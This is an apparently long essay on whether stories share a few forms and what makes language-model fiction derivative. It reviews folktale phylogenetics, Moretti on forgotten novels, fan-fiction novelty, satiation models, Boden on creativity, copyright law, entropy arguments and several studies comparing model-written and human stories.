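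None of these experiments measured interest directly. Participants retold a story because they were paid to, whereas outside the laboratory people also choose which stories to listen to and pass on. Breithaupt and colleagues cite research finding that people preferred to pass on the more disgusting urban legends. Memory limits what an oral tradition can preserve, but people often remember stories they don't want to hear again.

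### Family trees of folktales

Biologists work out how species are related from the traits they share by inheritance. *The Phylogeny of Little Red Riding Hood* (Tehrani, 2013) applies the same method to folktales, which suit it because tellers add and lose parts of a tale as they pass it down. A researcher records which traits each version has, and a program searches for the tree of descent that best explains the pattern.

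Graça da Silva and Tehrani (2016), in *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales*, compared the distribution of folktales with the existing family tree of the Indo-European languages. If parents hand tales down along with their language, peoples with related languages should share tales even when they live far apart, whereas distance should matter more if people mostly pick up tales from their neighbours. A number of tales correlated strongly with the language tree and not with distance. The researchers traced one of them, "The Smith and the Devil", to the Bronze Age.

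That would be a very long time for a story to survive, but it is not clear evidence that people preferred it. English speakers say "mother" and Germans say "Mutter" because both inherited the word, and nobody thinks it survived because it was more enjoyable than other words. A tale that people retold for thousands of years must have held their interest to some degree, but thousands of tales that died out may have done so too, and no archive of those exists for comparison.

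There are also doubts about the trees. Urban (2025), in *How oral traditions develop*, notes that earlier studies of European and Arctic folktales found that geography mattered more than descent, and adds a case from the Andes, the tale of Juan Oso (John the Bear). Juan is the son of a bear and a young woman the bear abducted. He escapes with his mother and has trouble fitting into human society. Spaniards brought the tale to South America in the sixteenth century, so the Andean versions have had at most about 500 years to diverge. Urban compared 41 of them, told by speakers of Quechuan languages, on 126 plot details.

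On the main coding, a version's place of origin explained only 7.6% of the variation, and the teller's dialect had no detectable relation to the plot. On an index where 0 means perfectly treelike and higher scores mean less treelike, the versions scored between 0.33 and 0.43. Other researchers had described a score of 0.26 on cultural data as only moderate evidence for a tree. Versions from a single village could differ almost as much as any two in the collection.

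Urban thinks this is because Andean storytellers recombine material freely, often to comment on events in their own community. In some versions a magic password opens the bear's cave, a detail that looks very much like it was borrowed from *Ali Baba*. In Europe the hero rescues princesses from a demon in the underworld, but in many Andean versions he fights a *condenado*, an undead creature from local tradition. The data are limited, since 26 of the versions survive only as Spanish summaries and each records a single telling. Still, they show that tellers varied the tale a great deal while keeping it recognisable. Neither the versions' common origin nor any liking for the underlying plot made the tellings alike.

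### What readers keep in print

Printed stories don't have to be remembered to survive, but people have to keep buying them. The literary historian Franco Moretti's essay "The Slaughterhouse of Literature" (2000), reprinted in *Distant Reading*, is about the books that readers let disappear. He estimates that even a generous canon of 200 nineteenth-century British novels would be about 0.5% of those published. "Readers, not professors, make canons", he argues. Each generation buys certain books, publishers keep those in print, and universities start teaching them much later. A book has to keep selling, but it doesn't have to sell well at first. The neglect of some famous books has also been exaggerated. *Moby-Dick*, for example, went through at least thirteen English and American editions between 1851 and 1900.

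Moretti wanted to know why readers kept reading Arthur Conan Doyle and forgot his rivals, and he suspected clues were the reason. He and his students began with about twenty detective stories, twelve of them from *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, and sorted them by a series of questions. They asked whether the story contains clues, whether the solution depends on them, whether the reader sees them before the detective explains them, and whether the reader could work out what they mean. Several of the rivals had no clues, others had clues that served no purpose, and none of the rivals passed the third question.

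But half of the *Adventures* dropped out there too. At most four of them had clues that a reader could work out, and on a strict reading none did. Moretti's explanation is that Conan Doyle discovered the device by accident while using clues to show off how clever Holmes was, and never fully understood it. Another possibility is that readers loved Holmes, and the clues survived because they were in his stories.

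For a larger sample, Moretti read 108 mystery stories that *The Strand Magazine* published between 1891 and 1899. If clues made stories sell, you would expect other writers to copy them and stories without them to become rarer. Neither happened in those years. Moretti suggests that the rivals were still looking for something better, or were too set in their ways to learn a new device, and he admits he has no data for later decades. He also fully accepts an objection from one of his students, Jessica Brent, that if you search forgotten books only for a device that made a famous author famous, all you can find is that they lack it.

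Moretti has evidence that readers select stories severely, but not that they select archetypes. An editor collected stories by Conan Doyle's rivals in the early 1970s, Penguin reissued them and the BBC made a series from them, and they went out of print again. Conan Doyle and his rivals all wrote about someone solving a mystery, so a liking for that form can't explain why readers kept him and dropped the others. Readers were selecting on differences between stories of the same form.

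Moretti thinks the writers in a genre diverge from each other, and most of them end up writing stories that readers ignore. He therefore rejects the usual picture of a genre as an archetype and its copies.

Sales also reflect what other people are buying. Acerbi (2016), in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, uses a choice of restaurants to distinguish two kinds of copying. If 60 people are eating in one restaurant and 40 in another, a newcomer who asks a random diner for advice has a 60% chance of going to the fuller one. A conformist, in the sense used in the study of cultural evolution, has a chance of more than 60%. Either kind of copying can make one restaurant dominant even if its food is no better. Conformity increases the fuller restaurant's share until nearly everyone eats there. Simple copying leaves the shares unchanged on average, but they vary by chance, and in a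 small enough town one restaurant may end up with all the diners.

Moretti relies on an economic model of this sort, in which the chance that someone picks a film is proportional to the share of previous filmgoers who picked it. As a result, 20% of films earn 80% of the revenue. The model doesn't explain why the first viewers liked a film, and Moretti proposes that the reason is its form rather than its advertising. In *El fin del comienzo*, a later reply to a critic, he points out that real hits gather momentum weeks after their release, when recommendations between friends have largely replaced publicity. That is a good reason to think that audiences, and not only studios, make hits. But recommendations can make a mediocre film popular as well as a good one, so popularity is a poor guide to how much better a hit is than other films. This is one more reason to distrust the download counts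 that seemed to show which emotional arcs readers prefer.

### Readers choose the familiar and applaud the new

Fan fiction, in which fans write new stories about existing characters, avoids some of these problems because it is mostly free and nobody advertises it. *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online* (Jing, DeDeo and colleagues, 2019) uses 671,908 English stories by 124,305 authors from the website Archive of Our Own. They came from 23 fandoms, the communities that form around a work such as *Sherlock Holmes*.

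To measure novelty they used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It described each story by the weights of 100 such topics. They averaged the weights over the stories that the same fandom had published in the previous six months, and scored a story by its distance from that average,

s = ½ D(f‖v) + ½ D(c‖v)

where f is the story's mix of topics, c is the average mix, v is the midpoint between the two, and D measures how far one distribution departs from another. A story with exactly the average mix scores 0. Low-scoring stories usually had common pairings of characters in common settings. One of the highest scores went to a story told by Groot, a tree-like Marvel character with a limited vocabulary, which consists of the sentence "I am Groot" 437 times.

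More novel stories tended to get fewer views, comments, bookmarks and "kudos" (the site's version of a like). This contradicts a popular theory in psychology that people like things best when they are somewhat new but not too new. If that were true here, a graph of popularity against novelty would look like an upside-down U. Jing and colleagues instead found a curve that falls almost all the way and turns up slightly at the end.

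But the people who opened the novel stories liked them more. The most novel quarter of stories had significantly more kudos per view than the least novel quarter. Both results can hold if fewer people open novel stories. Suppose 1,000 people open a familiar story and 60 leave kudos, while 300 open a novel one and 30 leave kudos. The novel story gets kudos from 10% of its readers and the familiar one from only 6%, but the familiar one still ends up with twice as many. Jing and colleagues conclude that familiarity attracts readers and novelty gives them enjoyment.

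The second half of that conclusion is less secure. The difference in kudos per view disappeared when novelty was measured by individual words instead of topics. Readers also choose what to open, and someone who clicks on a story that repeats "I am Groot" 437 times probably wanted something odd. The same story might please far fewer of the people who chose a romance. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers, by contrast, can't skip the strange one, though raters seem to have their own preference for the familiar.

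Evidence from other arts gives more support to a preference for moderate novelty. Jing and colleagues cite studies in which songs that differed somewhat from their contemporaries were more likely to reach the top of the American charts, and films that balanced the new and the familiar earned more. They point out that money and publicity complicate these results. A studio that believes in moderate novelty will spend more on moderately novel films, which then do well. Researchers have also made unpopular songs popular by placing them at the top of a chart.

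Familiar material does extremely well at the top of the film market. Eight of the ten highest-grossing films of 2021 were adaptations, sequels, remakes or parts of a series, as were nine of the top ten in 2022. Audiences paid to see Spider-Man's origin in 2002, 2012 and 2018. But these films repeat a hero and his world, and many of the most familiar fan fictions likewise repeat a couple or a setting. Neither result shows that audiences prefer a small number of plots.

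### What satiation does to a market

Whether selection reduces variety depends on how a story form's appeal changes as it becomes common. In an invented example, two forms, A and B, compete for readers, with appeals of 1.0 and 0.8. If these figures never change and readers keep moving to the more appealing form, A takes the whole market.

Now suppose readers tire of forms they see often, so that each form's appeal falls by 0.5 times its market share.

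| A's share | Appeal of A | Appeal of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.75 |

When A has half the market it is still the more appealing form, so it gains readers. When it has 90% it has become tiresome and loses them. The market settles at 70% for A and 30% for B, where the two are equally appealing. In general, if the appeals are a and b, with a the larger, and the strength of satiation is c, A's share settles at

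½ + (a − b) / 2c

as long as c is greater than a − b. If satiation is weaker than that, the better-liked form still takes everything.

Satiation also makes room for new forms. Once the market settles, A and B each have an appeal of 0.65, so a third form with an appeal of 0.7 can enter, although nobody would choose it over a fresh A or B. It ends up with about 7% of readers, but would have none without satiation.

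If people want what others are already reading, each form's appeal rises with its share, here by 0.5 times that share. A then wins only if it starts with more than 30% of the market. Below that, B takes the whole market, even though it is less appealing apart from its popularity. In this case selection removes variety, and the surviving form isn't necessarily the one readers would have liked best.

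Real audiences do both, and the evidence on which effect is stronger is mixed. Jing and colleagues found no limit to fan fiction readers' appetite for more of the same, which seems to suggest that these readers don't tire of it. But the study compared stories and didn't follow readers over time, so it would miss people who got tired of a fandom and left, because they stop producing views. Jing and colleagues also observe that popular music has had a high turnover of genres, and that hip-hop and electronic dance music grew from small underground scenes to worldwide popularity.

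The psychologist Colin Martindale based a theory of art history on satiation in *The Clockwork Muse* (1990). He argued that people get used to any level of surprise, so each generation of artists has to go further than the last to have the same effect. Poets first do this within a style by using stranger images and comparisons. When they can go no further within that style, they change it and can start again with tamer images. Martindale counted words in several centuries of British and French poetry and reported that the language became less predictable over time, while dreamlike content repeatedly rose and fell.

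The rise fits his theory better than the idea that audiences always want the familiar. The waves are less persuasive, because wavy lines are easy to find in noisy historical data, as the dispute over emotional arcs showed. Poetry may also be a special case, because poets read far more of it than most people do and will get bored with a style much sooner.

People probably tire of content faster than of form. Someone who has just finished a murder mystery may want another, but not with the same victim, culprit and country house. In the illustration, c would be small for forms and large for content. With appeals of 1.0 and 0.8 as before, one form takes the whole market when c is 0.1, while two sets of characters and events split readers 55% to 45% when c is 2. Human selection could then leave a culture with few forms but a great variety of stories. This is a conjecture, because none of the studies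 discussed here measured the two rates separately, but it would explain why detective fiction has lasted for more than a century even though its readers want a new story each time.

Satiation also starts over with each new audience. A parent may be sick of *Cinderella* by the time their four-year-old first hears it. A story form can therefore last for centuries even if everyone who encounters it eventually wants something else.

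## If the forms are few, what makes a story derivative?

"Derivative" can mean at least four things, and only one of them concerns story forms. So even if forms are few and readers keep them that way, it doesn't follow that models write derivative stories.

A story may share its form with others, as *Cinderella* does with *Aladdin* on Booker's list. It may resemble the other stories in a set so closely that someone who knows the set gets little from it. It may copy a particular work, in its wording or its detailed plot. Or it may recombine parts that everyone knows without adding anything. A story can be derivative in one of these senses and not in another:

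| Story | Shares a form | Resembles its set | Copies a work | Only recombines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Romeo and Juliet* | yes | no | plot only | no |
| The ten-thousandth lighthouse story | yes | yes | no | probably |
| A forgotten experimental novel, retyped | no | no | yes | no |
| Sentences drawn at random from a library | no | no | in scraps | yes |

How much a story resembles others depends on which stories we compare it with. A story about a lighthouse keeper named Elias might have seemed fresh in a magazine in 1950, but the same text is stale as one of thousands of similar answers to "Write a story". *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports self-similarity of 80% to 90% for most models and 30.8% for people. Copying, by contrast, depends only on the two texts being compared.

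The argument from archetypes is about forms, which human stories share as much as a model's do. But people who complain about model-written stories mean that the stories are all alike, taken from somebody's book, or put together from clichés. Each of those charges needs its own evidence, and the number of plots doesn't provide it.

### What a writer can add to a known form

The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) as the ability to come up with novel and valuable ideas, and described three ways of doing it. Combination links familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Macbeth pictures sleep as someone knitting up a frayed sleeve. Exploration finds things nobody had noticed within an accepted style, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Transformation changes one of the style's rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Agatha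 Christie did something like this to the detective novel when she made the narrator the murderer.

On this account, working within a known form is the normal way to be original. Boden thinks exploration makes up the vast majority of what even historically original artists and scientists do, and that Mozart spent most of his time on it. She also mentions that Shakespeare borrowed many of his plots.

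Some conceptual spaces contain far more possibilities than others. In an essay for a general audience, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Boden contrasts noughts and crosses, where people have already made every possible move countless times, with chess, where the number of possible moves is astronomically large. She puts sonnets and screenplays with chess. A short list of plots therefore doesn't imply that stories will be derivative, because a single plot, such as the quest, can still produce a vast number of different stories.

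Recombination isn't derivative in itself either, or Macbeth's line would be. Boden says that combining ideas creatively is not like shaking marbles in a bag, because there has to be some intelligible path between the ideas. So a story made of known parts is derivative only if putting them together has no point. Whether it has a point is a value judgement, and Boden concedes that values differ between cultures and that nobody could list all the meanings of "valuable". This charge is therefore the hardest of the four to test.

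In 2009 she thought that combination was the hardest kind of creativity for computers, because no program had an adult's general knowledge. Language models now largely have that knowledge. They can connect knitting with sleep, though they may still be poor at telling which connections are worth making.

### What copyright law leaves free

Copyright suits have forced judges to draw a line between copying a story and sharing its form. The best-known American case concerned *Abie's Irish Rose*, a hit play by Anne Nichols. In the play, a young Jewish man secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman. Their fathers, both religious zealots, disown them. The fathers make peace at Christmas, when they both bring presents for a grandchild and find that there are twins. Universal's film *The Cohens and The Kellys* also has a Jewish family, an Irish family, a secret marriage, furious fathers, a grandchild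 and a reconciliation. But the fathers in the film don't quarrel over religion, and they make peace after the Jewish father walks through the rain to give up a fortune that belongs to the Irish one.

In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, Judge Learned Hand (1930) explained that leaving out more and more of a play's incidents produces a series of "patterns of increasing generality", which may end in nothing more than the title. At some point the pattern becomes an idea, which anyone may use, though "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can". Nichols lost because the two works shared only a pattern of that kind, which Hand thought no more open to copyright than the outline of *Romeo and Juliet*.

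A judge still has an easier task than a critic who counts plots, because the judge only has to decide which side of the line one pair of works falls on.

Hand had no doubt that a play could infringe another by following its plot closely enough, and he thought the same might be true of characters. Copyright protects more of a work when the writer gives more detail. If *Twelfth Night* were under copyright, anyone could still write about a riotous knight who disturbs the household, but a close enough imitation of Sir Toby Belch might infringe.

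Hand also guessed that if Universal did take its theme from Nichols, it was probably because her success suggested that the subject would always be popular. That is selection by reader interest, or at least a studio's attempt to profit from it. It produced a second story with the same premise, but when Hand compared the two in detail, he found them "quite different".

Hand (1936), in *Sheldon et al. v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation et al*, pointed out that copyright, unlike a patent, doesn't require a work to be new. A writer who independently arrives at an old plot has copied nobody. Boden similarly distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history.

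But copyright law deals only with copying. Nobody owns the story of the lonely lighthouse keeper, so a model could write it ten thousand times without infringing, and readers would still be right to call the results derivative.

### How many stories fit one plot?

Information theory can measure how much a form leaves open. The entropy of a random choice is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x. It is the average amount of information, in bits, that it takes to say which outcome occurred. For a form F and a story, the general rule is

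H(F, story) = H(F) + H(story | F)

where the last term is the entropy that remains in the story once we know its form. If our scheme assigns every story exactly one form, then the story itself tells us the form. Naming the form as well adds no information, so the left side is just H(story):

H(story) = H(F) + H(story | F)

With seven plots, H(F) is at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. Suppose a writer who has picked a plot makes ten further choices, such as where the story takes place, what the heroine does for a living, who betrays her and how it ends. If each choice has four equally likely options and none affects the others, each adds 2 bits. Together the ten choices add 20 bits, which allows 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 stories for every plot.

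| What varies | Entropy | Number of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Seven plots and ten further choices | 22.8 bits | 7,340,032 |
| One plot and ten further choices | 20 bits | 1,048,576 |
| Seven plots and nothing else | 2.8 bits | 7 |

Losing six of the seven plots removes about an eighth of the entropy, while losing the choices that a plot leaves open removes nearly all of it. So if a model's stories are very much alike, a shortage of plots can explain only a small part of the similarity, and most of it must come from a lack of variety in those other choices.

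Ten choices is a very low estimate. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that a ten-thousand-word story takes at least ten thousand choices. Someone who writes a short prompt makes only a few, and Chiang thinks the model fills in the rest with an average of what other writers chose, which makes the result bland. In a student project, *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, Ghods, Liu and colleagues object that pretraining rewards matching the whole distribution of human text, not its average. This is true, but post-training has other goals.

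The calculation overstates variety, because real choices are not equally likely. Suppose that for each of the ten choices, the writer picks a favourite option 90% of the time, and the other three options split the remaining 10% equally. Each choice then carries only 0.63 bits, and the ten together carry 6.3, as much variety as about 77 equally likely stories. All of the million stories are still possible, but the writer produces the same one 35% of the time.

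The choices also aren't independent. A story set in a lighthouse tends to include a keeper, a storm and a missing ship. If the first choice settled the other nine, all ten together would carry only 2 bits, and each plot would have four stories. Human writers' choices are linked in the same way, so 20 bits is the maximum for anyone choosing from these options. The calculation proves that having few plots doesn't limit writers to few stories, but it doesn't measure how many different stories people or models actually tell.

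More seriously, bits don't measure what readers care about. Four colours for the heroine's coat add as many bits as four endings, and a page of random letters has more entropy than any page of Conan Doyle. Readers clearly care about more than form, since those who kept Conan Doyle in print dropped rivals who wrote the same kind of story. A million different quests therefore need not bore them as one quest told a million times would. But readers may notice only a small part of the variety that entropy measures.

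### Scoring novelty against existing text

Researchers who measure originality at scale usually check how much of a text already exists elsewhere by looking for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) built such a measure, the Creativity Index, and compared texts with 900 million web documents.

Computing the index starts with choosing a minimum length L and finding every run of at least L words that also occurs in the collection. The share of words outside these runs is the text's L-uniqueness. In the invented sentence "The keeper climbed the stairs and lit the marmalade", for example, the first six words might occur together on the web, while no run of five or more words that includes any of the last three does. Three of the nine words, or 33%, would then be unique when L is 5. When L is 7, nothing would match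 and the figure would be 100%. The index adds up these figures over a range of lengths, so a text scores high if even its short phrases are hard to find elsewhere.

Passages from published books scored on average 52.2% higher than passages that models wrote from the same opening sentences. Across novels, poems and speeches, the average gap was 66.2%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. The comparison is demanding because the models were early ones, such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2, and the human texts came from professional writers and famous speakers. Scores also vary considerably among published books. *The Hunger Games*, for example, scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*.

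Lu and colleagues also compared three models before and after post-training. The index fell by an average of 30.1% when they counted only exact matches, but by 8.9% when they also counted close paraphrases, so much of the loss was in wording. They suspect the models had learned a style that raters like.

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, got the opposite result. They defined novelty as the harmonic mean of originality and quality,

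novelty = 2oq / (o + q)

where o is the share of a text's n-grams that don't occur in the model's own training data, and q is a score from 0 to 1 given by GPT-4o. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so neither gibberish nor a well-chosen plagiarism does well. They had models complete very simple children's stories, write lines of poetry and solve practical problems with household objects. Post-training increased originality on all three tasks. For stories, the share of unseen five-word runs rose from 37% to 42%, and for poetry from 41% to 71%.

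Both studies tested OLMo, so the choice of model alone doesn't explain why they disagree. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the reference text, since Lu and colleagues searched a general web collection, while their own study searched the model's training data. The tasks and scoring also differed, and the result from Padmakumar and colleagues rests on a single pair of models. Until someone runs both measures on the same stories, we can't reliably tell from either result whether post-training makes a model's wording less original. Padmakumar and colleagues also conclude that models write less novel text than people, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote their reference stories for children, so that part of the study includes no human writers.

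Rare wording may not even be a sign of creativity. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers read passages of about 400 words, half from fiction in *The New Yorker* and half from OLMo models. They judged whether individual expressions made sense alone, made sense in context, and were novel. An expression counted as creative if it passed all three tests.

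Writers were more likely to judge an expression creative if its wording was rarer, but about 91% of their judgements on the rarest quarter of expressions were that they weren't creative. Many rejections were to be expected, since writers seldom called any expression novel, but a rarity score that is wrong this often can't replace their judgement. The score also misses good writing in plain words. About a quarter of the creative expressions were less rare than average, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human story. In a small follow-up with newer models, GPT-5 wrote of "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The wording is extremely rare, but a writer judged that it didn't fit its context.

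In text from the OLMo models, rarer wording was less likely to make sense in context. Human writing had no such pattern. So a rise in a model's n-gram novelty score may only reflect more sentences that don't make sense.

Counting n-grams also doesn't measure whether a plot is original. A retelling of *Cinderella* in entirely new wording would get a high score, and so would each of ten thousand lighthouse stories if none of them reused a phrase from the web. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring how rare a story's narrative choices are. Human stories average the 71st percentile for rarity, and model stories the 49th.

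### Copying books from memory

Models can also be derivative by reproducing the text of existing books. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* with 81 copyrighted books and three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They gave a model a summary of a passage and checked how much of the book's wording it reproduced.

At first, GPT-4o followed the summary in its own words and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. It copied the plot but not the expression, which is roughly the distinction Hand drew, though a court might still object if the plot were detailed enough.

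After further training on a set of books, called fine-tuning, the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books outside that set, including single verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on one novelist's work was enough to make the models reproduce books by dozens of unrelated authors, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories made them reproduce very little. The models must therefore have stored the text during pretraining.

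The headline percentages overstate how complete the copying usually was. They include every run of five or more matching words, pooled over a hundred attempts at each passage. In the tests on unrelated authors, about three quarters of the matching text was in runs of five to nine words. But the copying from some books was clearly extensive. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than fifty words.

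Liu and colleagues could compare Llama 3.1 before and after post-training because its developer released both versions. The base model recited books readily. The post-trained version did so much less, but fine-tuning brought most of the text back. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that post-training increases overlap with the web, because a model can stop reciting long passages from particular books and still use more stock phrases, becoming less derivative in one sense and more so in another.

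The models reproduced more text from popular books. Across the 81 books, the amount of text reproduced had a correlation of 0.70 with the number of ratings on the review site Goodreads. Reader interest does seem to make models more derivative here, probably because people quote and repost the books they love, so the same sentences appear many times in the training data. But this repetition teaches a model the wording of *Coraline*, and another story about a child who finds a door to another world could have the same archetype without sharing a sentence.

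## Do models use fewer story forms than human writers?

GPT-4 almost never wrote a tragedy. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) took plot summaries of recent English-language films from Wikipedia, leaving out the best-known films in case the model had memorised them. They gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 each film's genre, a disguised title and the opening situation, and had it write its own summary. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis then sorted 440 human and generated summaries into the six arcs from the Project Gutenberg study and a seventh, in which the protagonist's fortunes fall and recover twice.

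| Arc | Films | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a hole (fall, rise) | most common | over 50% |
| Tragedy (fall) | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus (fall, rise, fall) | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Rags to riches (rise) | 4.4% | 13.0% |

GPT-4 apparently favoured happy endings whether or not the arc was common among the films. The first row looks like good evidence for the pessimist, since the model used the most popular human form even more often than people did. But amplifying common forms can't explain the other rows. Among the films, a steady fall was three times as common as a steady rise, but in GPT-4's summaries it was only a tenth as common. Lowering the temperature, for example, couldn't cause that reversal, because it makes likely options likelier without changing their order.

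The annotators judged the protagonist's fortunes directly, so this comparison avoids the word lists and sliding windows that undermined the Gutenberg curves. It can't show that there are seven arcs, because the annotators had to choose from a list of seven. They also disagreed fairly often. Their agreement was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

GPT-4 still used several arcs. The entropy of its arc choices was at most about 2.1 bits, equivalent to between four and five equally common arcs. This maximum assumes that the three arcs missing from the table split the remaining summaries equally. Seven equally common arcs would give 2.8 bits.

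GPT-4 could also write the arcs it rarely used, but not reliably. When Tian and colleagues asked for a particular arc, it succeeded 54% of the time on average, with 71% for man in a hole, 64% for Oedipus and 33% for a steady fall. Without a request for a particular arc, it wrote a steady fall about once in 77 stories. Specifying the arc also made the stories more varied in theme and conflict, but not in setting.

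In the generated summaries, the event that sets the plot going, the change of plans and the point of no return came at about the same points as in the human ones. The major setback and the climax came too early, which left less room for trouble, and Tian and colleagues think this made the stories less suspenseful. This may be partly due to the task, because a Wikipedia editor condenses an existing film, whereas GPT-4 had to invent a plot at the length of a summary. One annotator complained that the characters never faced real risk and conflicts ended with people "talking it out" or some "community effort".

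### The same homecoming for 236 countries

Community effort also resolves most of the stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected from gpt-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in January 2025. They used the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", changing the nationality each time. They included "potential" because in early tests without it, the model often summarised an existing novel.

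In the typical American story, a woman comes back to her small hometown after stressful years in the city. A neighbour or childhood friend tells her that people are leaving, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she stays. In the Norwegian version, a girl, often just back from the city, meets forest spirits who warn her that people and nature are out of balance, and she organises the village. In one story for Ghana, young people have forgotten their traditions because of smartphones, and the protagonist puts on a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. A few stories start differently. Some Indian protagonists want to leave their village to get an education, but many come back.

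None of the classical forms describes this plot very well. Campbell's hero starts by leaving home, but the American heroine has usually returned home before the main story begins, and the plot omits most of the hero's trials. It seldom has a villain more threatening than a property developer. The plot does fit Dundes's pattern of a lack that is then made good, but that pattern is broad enough to fit almost any story.

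Rettberg and Wigers read the stories for four nationalities closely and sampled many others. They found that after the first ten stories from a country, the same kinds of content kept recurring. They didn't count how many of the 11,800 stories follow the plot, so their conclusion is a judgement by experienced readers. The prompt may also have encouraged the result, since a person asked by a stranger for "a potential Norwegian story" might well write about fjords and old customs too.

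### Propp's functions in Chinese web fiction

Propp's method allows a more exact comparison, because it turns a plot into a sequence of symbols. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, adapted his list of plot functions to Chinese web novels, which can run to millions of words. Their 34 functions include the hero's memory loss and the arrival of a "golden finger", an extraordinary ability or advantage for the hero.

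Ma and colleagues gave the same opening to three models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32b and Doubao-pro, and had each model continue it five times. Doubao-pro used only two sequences of functions, which were identical except that one had a fight where the other had a loss of memory. They conclude that models reproduce rigid templates, but the results for the other two models are less clear. Neither repeated a sequence, although all five continuations from DeepSeek-R1 included a victory or defeat. Across all three models, nine of the fifteen continuations contained a direct fight with an enemy.

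Nobody asked human writers to continue the same opening, so we can't tell whether they would have varied more. The human novels were also quite formulaic. Ma and colleagues looked at six common kinds of episode, such as battles and difficult tasks, and found that at least 60% of the sampled examples of each kind followed the same pattern. A battle, for instance, usually goes from an opening scene to a fight to a victory or defeat, so DeepSeek-R1 is following the genre's conventions when it writes one that way.

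Their explanation is that models don't understand narrative functions. In a test on two short passages, the best models identified only 36% of the functions correctly. But labelling functions is a different skill from using them, and many successful novelists would probably fail the same test.

### 304 questions about each story

StoryScope is the largest comparison and uses the newest models. Russell and colleagues took 10,272 published short stories from Books3, a dataset of books. For each story, Gemini 2.5 Flash inferred a prompt that could have led to it, giving the main characters, the setting, the direction of the theme and an approximate length. The researchers then had five models write a story from every prompt: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models refused to write 24 of the stories, which left 61,608 including the originals, with an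 average length of about 4,750 words.

Russell and colleagues set aside 100 prompts and their 600 stories to decide what to measure. GPT-5.1 first summarised each story under ten headings, such as plot, setting and time, so that later steps would depend less on wording. It then compared the six stories for each prompt, with their authorship hidden, and turned the differences into multiple-choice questions. One question asks how often the story jumps across time, on a scale of 1 to 5. Another asks whether the protagonist's choices or outside events bring about the resolution. Three rounds produced 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304.

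Gemini 3 Flash then read every story and answered the questions. When it repeated this five times on a sample, its agreement with itself was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Two people also answered 240 of the questions, spread over 12 stories. Their agreement with Gemini was 0.91 and 0.77, and their agreement with each other was 0.74. Twelve stories is a small sample, but Gemini's answers seem to be about as reliable as a person's.

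Russell and colleagues then tested whether these answers could distinguish human stories from generated ones. They removed 47 questions that depended on style, trained a classifier made of decision trees on the answers to the other 257, and tested it on stories from prompts it had not seen. It scored 93.2%, the average of its F1 scores for human and generated stories. An F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most of the stories in a group and rarely puts other stories in it. The score did not change when they compared stories of similar length. Removing clichés and purple prose from a set of Gemini's stories lowered the score by only 1.6 points.

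Programs that look at the words themselves do even better, at over 99%, so nobody needs StoryScope in order to catch a model. Its value is that it finds differences in how the stories work:

| Narrative choice | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Protagonist's choice settles the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
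| Characters debate philosophy | 34% | 59% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion shown mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |

Model stories were also slightly more linear, averaging 2.1 on the five-point scale for jumps in time, compared with 2.4 for human stories. Most human short stories evidently stay fairly close to chronological order, and more than half have no subplot.

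The subplot figures probably exaggerate the difference. DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi wrote only about half as many words as the prompts asked for, and a shorter story has less room for a subplot. The prompts were also inferred from finished stories, and may leave out their subplots. If a story about two sisters selling their mother's house has a subplot about a neighbour's missing dog, but the prompt mentions only the sisters and the house, nothing in the prompt would lead a model to add the dog. A second human writer might leave it out too, but Russell and colleagues had no human stories written from the prompts. Editors had also worked on the original stories, while the model stories were first attempts.

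### A different region and a smaller one

The detection score shows only that human and model stories differ, not which are more varied. Similarly, a program could tell limericks from sonnets almost perfectly without showing which vary more.

Some rows of the table suggest that model stories are less varied than human ones. For example, 79% of model stories have no subplots, compared with 57% of human stories, so the model stories are more alike in that respect. In other rows, the two groups differ but the model stories are no less varied. Characters debate philosophy in 34% of human stories and 59% of model stories, so the model stories are slightly closer to an even split.

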